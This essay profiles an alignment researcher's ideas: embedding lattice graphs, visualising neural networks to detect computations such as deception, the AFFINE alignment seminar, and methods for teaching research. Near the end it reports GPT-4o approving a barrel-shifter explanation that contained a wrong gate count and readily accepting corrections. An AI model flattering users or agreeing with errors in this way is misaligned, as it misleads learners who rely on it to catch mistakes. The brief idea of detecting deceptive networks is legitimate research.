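In a separate exchange, a commenter asked how anyone would come to have a graph of 10<sup>100</sup> vertices and know it was a neat grid. Someone who knew this could use the grid's symmetries to skip most of the work. The commenter estimated that only about a trillion distinct nodes remain if nodes that differ only in the order of their coordinates count as the same. The exact number is 109!/(100! × 9!), or about four trillion. For a journey that starts in a corner, where all the axes are interchangeable, even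 breadth-first search could go through these in a little over an hour at Mayer's speed. The commenter thought it would be better still to examine the process that generates the graph and translate its output directly into coordinates, without building a graph.

Mayer replied that the graph is given. It is expected to contain lattices, but nobody knows where, and it is too big to search in full. The program therefore has to embed parts of the graph without traversing all of it.

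This makes the problem more interesting and much harder. Hidden lattices are reasonable to expect, because things that can change independently of one another produce a grid, as the dials do. Finding the coordinates then means discovering the dials inside an unfamiliar machine, which is close to the factoring that Mayer wants from a readable world model. But none of the methods above is enough for this. A program could still recognise a small square, but it could not tell from the square how far the lattice extended, and other parts of the graph might contain squares by accident. The post solves the part of the problem that comes after a system has found the right description of the world, while Mayer is mainly interested in how a system could find that description.

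### Pictures of neural networks

Mayer has also considered looking for structure in existing neural networks by visualising them, but lists this project as shelved. The idea comes from reverse engineering, in which people work out what software does without its source code. Some tools can draw a picture of any binary file, for example by treating every three consecutive bytes as the coordinates of a point in a cube. Plain English text gathers in one region of the cube because letters use a narrow range of byte values, while machine code for a common type of processor forms a different pattern. After seeing a few labelled pictures of machine code, a person can instantly recognise it in an unlabelled file.

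Mayer hoped to do the same for the computations inside a network. Ideally, someone could tell from a picture whether the network was running a search, optimising for something, modelling other agents or doing computations associated with thinking about how to deceive.

Mayer expected the technique to fail if someone applied it directly, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose two neurons in the same layer trade places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing connections. The stored numbers are now in a different order, so the picture changes, but the network gives the same output for every input. A layer of *n* neurons can be arranged in

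*n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 2 × 1

ways. Three neurons have six arrangements, and a thousand neurons have more than 10<sup>2,567</sup>. The arrangements of different layers multiply, so two layers of three neurons give 36 versions of the same network. A file is different, because changing the order of its bytes usually ruins it.

Mayer proposes to fix this by always using one arrangement, for example by sorting the neurons in each layer by the sum of their input weights. If three neurons have input weights (2, −1), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the sums are 1, 3 and 2, so the second and third neurons swap places. Mayer thought of building this into training, so that equivalent computations would always end up with the same parameters, whatever random numbers the network started from. Engineers could also sort the neurons after training without changing what the network computes.

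Sorting removes differences in order, but other differences remain. Many networks use neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's input weights and constant term by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's behaviour the same. But it also makes the sum of the input weights ten times larger, which can change the neuron's place in the order. An engineer could standardise the scale too, but two training runs can also produce networks that compute things differently, and no reordering would make those match. The sum is also a crude measure, because neurons with similar sums may have unrelated functions. Neighbouring parts of the picture may therefore have nothing to do with each other.

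Even a picture that came out the same every time would need someone to interpret it. People can learn to recognise machine code because they have many files they already know are machine code. To learn what deception looks like, they would need networks they already knew were deceptive, and the pattern would have to be the same in networks they had not seen. Recognising a pattern also doesn't explain the computation behind it, so a picture might help someone recognise the Fourier network that Mayer described to Byrnes without showing them what it was doing.

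## How to do alignment research, and how to teach it

In about January 2026, Mayer criticised a plan for the Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar, a month-long course for which a group called AFFINE was raising money on Manifund. AFFINE's appeal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), proposed bringing about 35 people to a chateau in the Czech countryside and teaching them the hardest parts of aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Participants needed no prior knowledge of AI safety. Each would choose a topic from a list, read and talk about it until they understood it, and then teach it to the others. AFFINE didn't expect promising new research from the month, or even from the year-long fellowship it hoped to offer about ten of the participants afterwards.

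Mayer objected that the organisers seemed to have no model of how people become good at alignment research. Mayer took their phrase "deep technical engagement" to mean studying existing literature, and expected this to fail, or at least not to work reliably. Alignment is hard partly because nobody has a good model of the problem yet, so no book contains the next step. Mayer thinks researchers have to notice when they are confused and think the confusion through until some of it clears. When there is no obvious next step, they have to keep looking at the problem from different angles, perhaps for a long time.

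Some of Mayer's own comments show this on a small scale. Around September 2024, Mayer responded to a claim that people learn what they value by treating reward, roughly what feels good to them, as evidence. Mayer imagined a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't endorse it and avoids doing it. The enjoyment and the wish to avoid it both look like values, but they seem to be different kinds, and Mayer wanted to know exactly how they differ. The example turns a vague unease into a question someone can work on, though it doesn't answer that question.

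In another comment, Mayer uses a small example to think about a question concerning imperfect maximisers. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly has its code changed slightly, so that it plays worse but has the same objective. In a sense the damaged program "wants" to be the original, because a general enough optimiser that could rewrite its own code would repair itself. A real noughts-and-crosses program can't reason about its own code, so the example leaves out the hardest part, but it does provide a concrete program to examine.

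### Studying as an escape

When Mayer tried to teach people to do alignment research, the main difficulty was getting them to seriously attempt the hard problems. Some got distracted by attractive problems that they could solve but that didn't matter much. Others turned to studying mathematics, or to reading the work of the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy or the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning popular on LessWrong. Mayer has nothing against any of this in itself. But even when linear algebra is difficult, there is a clear way to learn it, so studying it is a respectable way to avoid a problem with no clear path to a solution.

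This is plausible but hard to apply, because preparing and escaping look the same from outside and Mayer doesn't explain how to tell them apart. A student who can name the confusion a chapter might clear up is probably not escaping, but one who plans to finish the whole subject before starting research may well be.

Mayer knew of only one person, Wentworth, who had thought seriously about these skills and then tried to teach them on a fairly large scale. Mayer had taken part in Wentworth's MATS stream and thought Wentworth got a lot right but taught only a fraction of the necessary skills. Mayer described Mayer's own list as incomplete too, but still expected the seminar to do some good.

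Mateusz Bagiński, who was responsible for designing the programme, replied around February. He agreed that it is hard to keep working on the real problem rather than drift to an easier one. He wrote that the organisers knew this and would try hard to teach the skills, though they didn't expect most people to acquire them. But they wanted participants to understand the problem first. Knowing what others had tried would show them which lines of thought fail and why. The participants who best grasped the key points would be the most promising candidates for learning the harder skills over the following 11 months. Bagiński thought even a partial understanding would improve public debate and policy.

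Bagiński's point about failed lines of thought is a good reason to read the literature, since a beginner who ignores it may spend months on an idea that somebody refuted years ago. But Mayer had asked what mental procedures research requires and how to train them, and Bagiński did not say. Around March, Mayer recommended that the organisers use the seminar to find out which skills matter.

Several researchers who commented under AFFINE's appeal were also unhappy with existing training. Lucius Bushnaq often got the impression that recent MATS graduates had not even heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years on alignment at MIRI, a research institute known for its theoretical work, thought learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, with little feedback. He suggested setting aside time for two-hour walks alone. He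 also wanted participants to get full credit for presenting a basic question they had thought about without answering, so they would not feel pressure to produce results.

Richard Ngo, another commenter, was excited about the seminar but worried about its mood. He thought people who set out to solve an extremely difficult problem are not in a good state of mind to think of promising directions, and he would rather they learned why alignment is interesting. If he is right, urging students to seriously try to solve alignment could make some of them worse at it.

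### What the seminar became

A private funder paid for the seminar, which ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026. In its call for applications, *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, AFFINE promised a full month of learning, explaining and practice in debate. Thirty people took part. Despite his earlier criticism, Mayer is listed as one of 19 mentors in AFFINE's retrospective, written about a month after the seminar ended.

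The organisers had a problem much like Mayer's. They told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It eventually helped to tell them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory, that nobody could make much progress on it in a month, and that they only had to look in roughly the right direction. The organisers point to the many whiteboards that participants then filled and refilled instead of reading or writing papers.

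On scales of one to ten, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. They evidently enjoyed the month and felt they had learned a lot, but these ratings are their own impressions from soon after the event and don't show whether anyone became better at research. The organisers admit they can't measure how freely participants came to think, which was what they cared about most.

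Their plans for the next seminar are closer to what Mayer had asked for. They want to add workshops on skills such as builder-breaker, an exercise in which one person proposes a solution and another looks for a case where it fails. In a later funding request, AFFINE proposes to study Wentworth's MATS programme and MIRI's workshops, and to test the effect of teaching material on people. AFFINE received $10,000 for this preparation, and the second seminar is due in January 2027.

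### Staying with the blank wall

In a reply to Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Mayer had described a way to teach these skills. Wentworth begins with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Later he describes a researcher called Carol. When she takes up a hard problem, she sees no way to start, so within seconds she flinches away and returns to easier problems.

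Mayer had spent about ten hours trying to teach people how to think, and sometimes tried to bring them to this wall on purpose. Together with Mayer's advice on keeping a log, the reply gives a procedure:

1. Write down all the easy ideas, until no more come.
2. Stay with the same problem after the ideas run out.
3. Think aloud throughout.
4. Keep a log of why each step seemed worth taking.

The third step lets the teacher see when a student has reached the wall, because a student who has been talking steadily goes quiet. Mayer believes the real work starts then, and that before this students mostly say things they already knew. Students usually need to hear that they are doing great and should not change the subject. Most students fail earlier than Carol does, before they have found the hard part of the problem.

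Mayer reports that people who keep staring at the wall often have ideas so good that Mayer feels the need to write them down. This evidence is personal experience from only ten hours of teaching. Mayer measured no results and judged the ideas personally, and people can like an idea that later turns out to be wrong. There was also no comparison group, so students might have done just as well by taking a walk or reading a relevant chapter.

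Mayer also doesn't think that people should stare forever. In one exercise, players of a puzzle game plan their whole solution before moving, and may switch to free experimenting after three serious attempts. Mayer suggested that players should experiment only until they learn something that would help them make a better plan, and then go back to planning. The exercise's designer agreed that this was better if there was enough time, and explained that the original rule came from a workshop with a time limit. In alignment research, the missing information may well be in a mathematics textbook, so a student who followed Mayer's rule would sometimes return to the linear algebra that Mayer regards as an escape.

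The log helps with a different way of losing track of one's research. In a late 2024 note called "You Need a Research Log", Mayer describes getting sidetracked, finding that the side issue looks unpromising, and dropping everything to do something else. Later it turns out that the original reason was good and that going back a few steps would have been enough. For example, someone working on Mayer's lattice-graph puzzle might record that they want coordinates so that they can avoid searching the whole graph. If one way of finding coordinates fails, they can see from the entry that another might still be worth trying.

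Mayer distinguishes keeping this log from taking notes on existing material. The log records how someone generates knowledge about an unsolved problem, when they are probably wrong even about what the problem is. One commenter who puts research notes online had let them lapse for a few months while preparing a conference paper, which suggests that the habit is hard to keep up under a deadline. When another commenter asked whether there was any method for such problems, Mayer pointed to one but said it was only a small piece of what Mayer does and that many important parts were probably still missing.

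### Persistence and the example of physicists

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth also remarks that physicists tend to see ways to start on the hard problems where others see none. Mayer, who had not studied physics extensively, offered an explanation after thinking about it for 30 minutes. Physicists have to build models that predict the real world. This takes mathematics, often programming, and an understanding of scientific method, which Mayer thinks mathematicians can largely do without. A mathematician may decide that an approach doesn't work, but a physicist knows that the phenomenon happens, so there must be some way to model it. Mayer suspects that this trains physicists not to give up.

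Mayer thinks the most important cognitive skill is not giving up, and he ranks it well above any particular technical knowledge. Someone who refuses to give up on a hard and important problem will eventually learn whatever it requires.

But physics may attract stubborn people rather than produce them. Physicists also have two advantages over researchers in agent foundations. They can often run an experiment that shows an idea is wrong, whereas someone trying to define agency may persist with a mistaken definition for years. And when physicists study a phenomenon, they know there is something to explain, but a watertight case for alignment may not exist.

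Persistence is also easier if the work is attractive. Mayer wants the thought of starting a useful task to come up by itself, and to feel pulled towards the task. Programming often has this effect on Mayer, but mathematics more often provokes an aversion to starting. Mayer's test of success is that stopping becomes a problem, because Mayer thinks preventing overwork is much easier than creating motivation. The pull has to be towards the right task, though, and Mayer admits to having often procrastinated by making random improvements to a computer's desktop.

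### Learning what others already know

Mayer learns an established subject, such as information theory or compilers, mainly by trying to write the textbook, and looks at existing material only when really stuck. The purpose is to practise on problems that are hard but not extremely hard, because someone who has already read all the textbooks has only extremely hard problems left.

Information theory shows how this might go. The would-be author first has to decide how much information someone gains from learning that an event of probability *p* has happened. Two independent coin tosses should give twice as much as one, but their probabilities multiply: ½ × ½ = ¼. The measure *I* must therefore turn multiplication into addition,

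*I*(*pq*) = *I*(*p*) + *I*(*q*),

and a logarithm does this. With *I*(*p*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, one toss gives 1 bit and two give 2 bits. A reader could learn the formula in a minute, but someone who has had to look for it also knows why it contains a logarithm.

Mayer says that this method is very slow and that people can probably overdo it, as Mayer probably does. A commenter on one of Mayer's notes about confusion, from around September 2024, agreed that a person who is never confused is probably staying on familiar ground, but argued that very small steps still count as learning as long as they keep coming. In the commenter's view, a path of such steps rarely arises naturally, but a teacher can prepare one that is both educational and pleasant.

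For established subjects this is probably the better advice, because teachers know the material and can divide it into steps. Nobody can do that for an unsolved problem. A student might therefore learn most mathematics in small steps and practice working without them on a few chosen problems.

Students also have a lot to learn from existing research. Mayer once asked which research MIRI had not engaged with enough, and which kinds alignment researchers most underused. The answer was learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. Learning theory studies what a system can learn from a given amount of data, complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs, and control theory studies how to keep a changing system in a desired state. All three are relevant to Mayer's plan for an algorithm that learns a model of the world and acts on it. Nobody could reinvent much of them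 in a reasonable time, so a student who avoided reading for fear of escaping would miss tools that the work probably needs.

### Explaining a concept to a language model

Mayer also uses language models to learn well-known technical material. Mayer first asks the model to explain a concept, then opens a separate branch of the conversation for each question about the answer, which keeps the context short and saves money. Throughout, Mayer explains the concept back to the model in Mayer's own words, and the model ideally corrects any mistakes. When Mayer described this routine in late 2024, Mayer had exchanged about 200,000 words with such models, mostly in this way, and thought that they detected mistakes more often than not. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, seemed much better at this than the older GPT-3.

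Explaining an idea is useful even if the listener adds little. Mayer likes people to ask him forcefully why and how, because answering exposes gaps in his understanding and brings back half-forgotten insights. A language model is available for this at any hour, but it is a good check on understanding only if it detects errors in the explanation.

Mayer's own example, a barrel shifter, gives some reason for doubt. A barrel shifter is a circuit that moves all the bits of a number sideways by a chosen distance. For 64-bit numbers it can have six stages, which shift by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places and can each be on or off. To shift by 13, the circuit turns on the stages for 8, 4 and 1. Mayer explained this correctly but gave the number of gates as 64<sup>6</sup>, about 69 billion. Each stage needs one two-way switch per bit, so the circuit needs 64 × 6 = 384 switches, each made of a few gates.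 The model replied that Mayer had understood the concept exactly. The error may have been only a slip of notation, but a careful listener would have caught it.

A commenter asked whether Mayer had ever made mistakes on purpose to see if the model would agree with them. Mayer replied that the commenter could easily test this, and that the model quite often caught real mistakes. It was also quite often wrong, and usually agreed at once when Mayer corrected it. This is a problem when using the model to catch mistakes, because it may also accept incorrect objections.

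According to AFFINE's retrospective, by mid-2026 models were getting very good at well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer, such as those in coding and technical mathematics. The organisers expect models to improve more slowly at finding the right question, because good work of that kind is harder to judge and reward. They therefore expect progress to depend on people who understand the problem.
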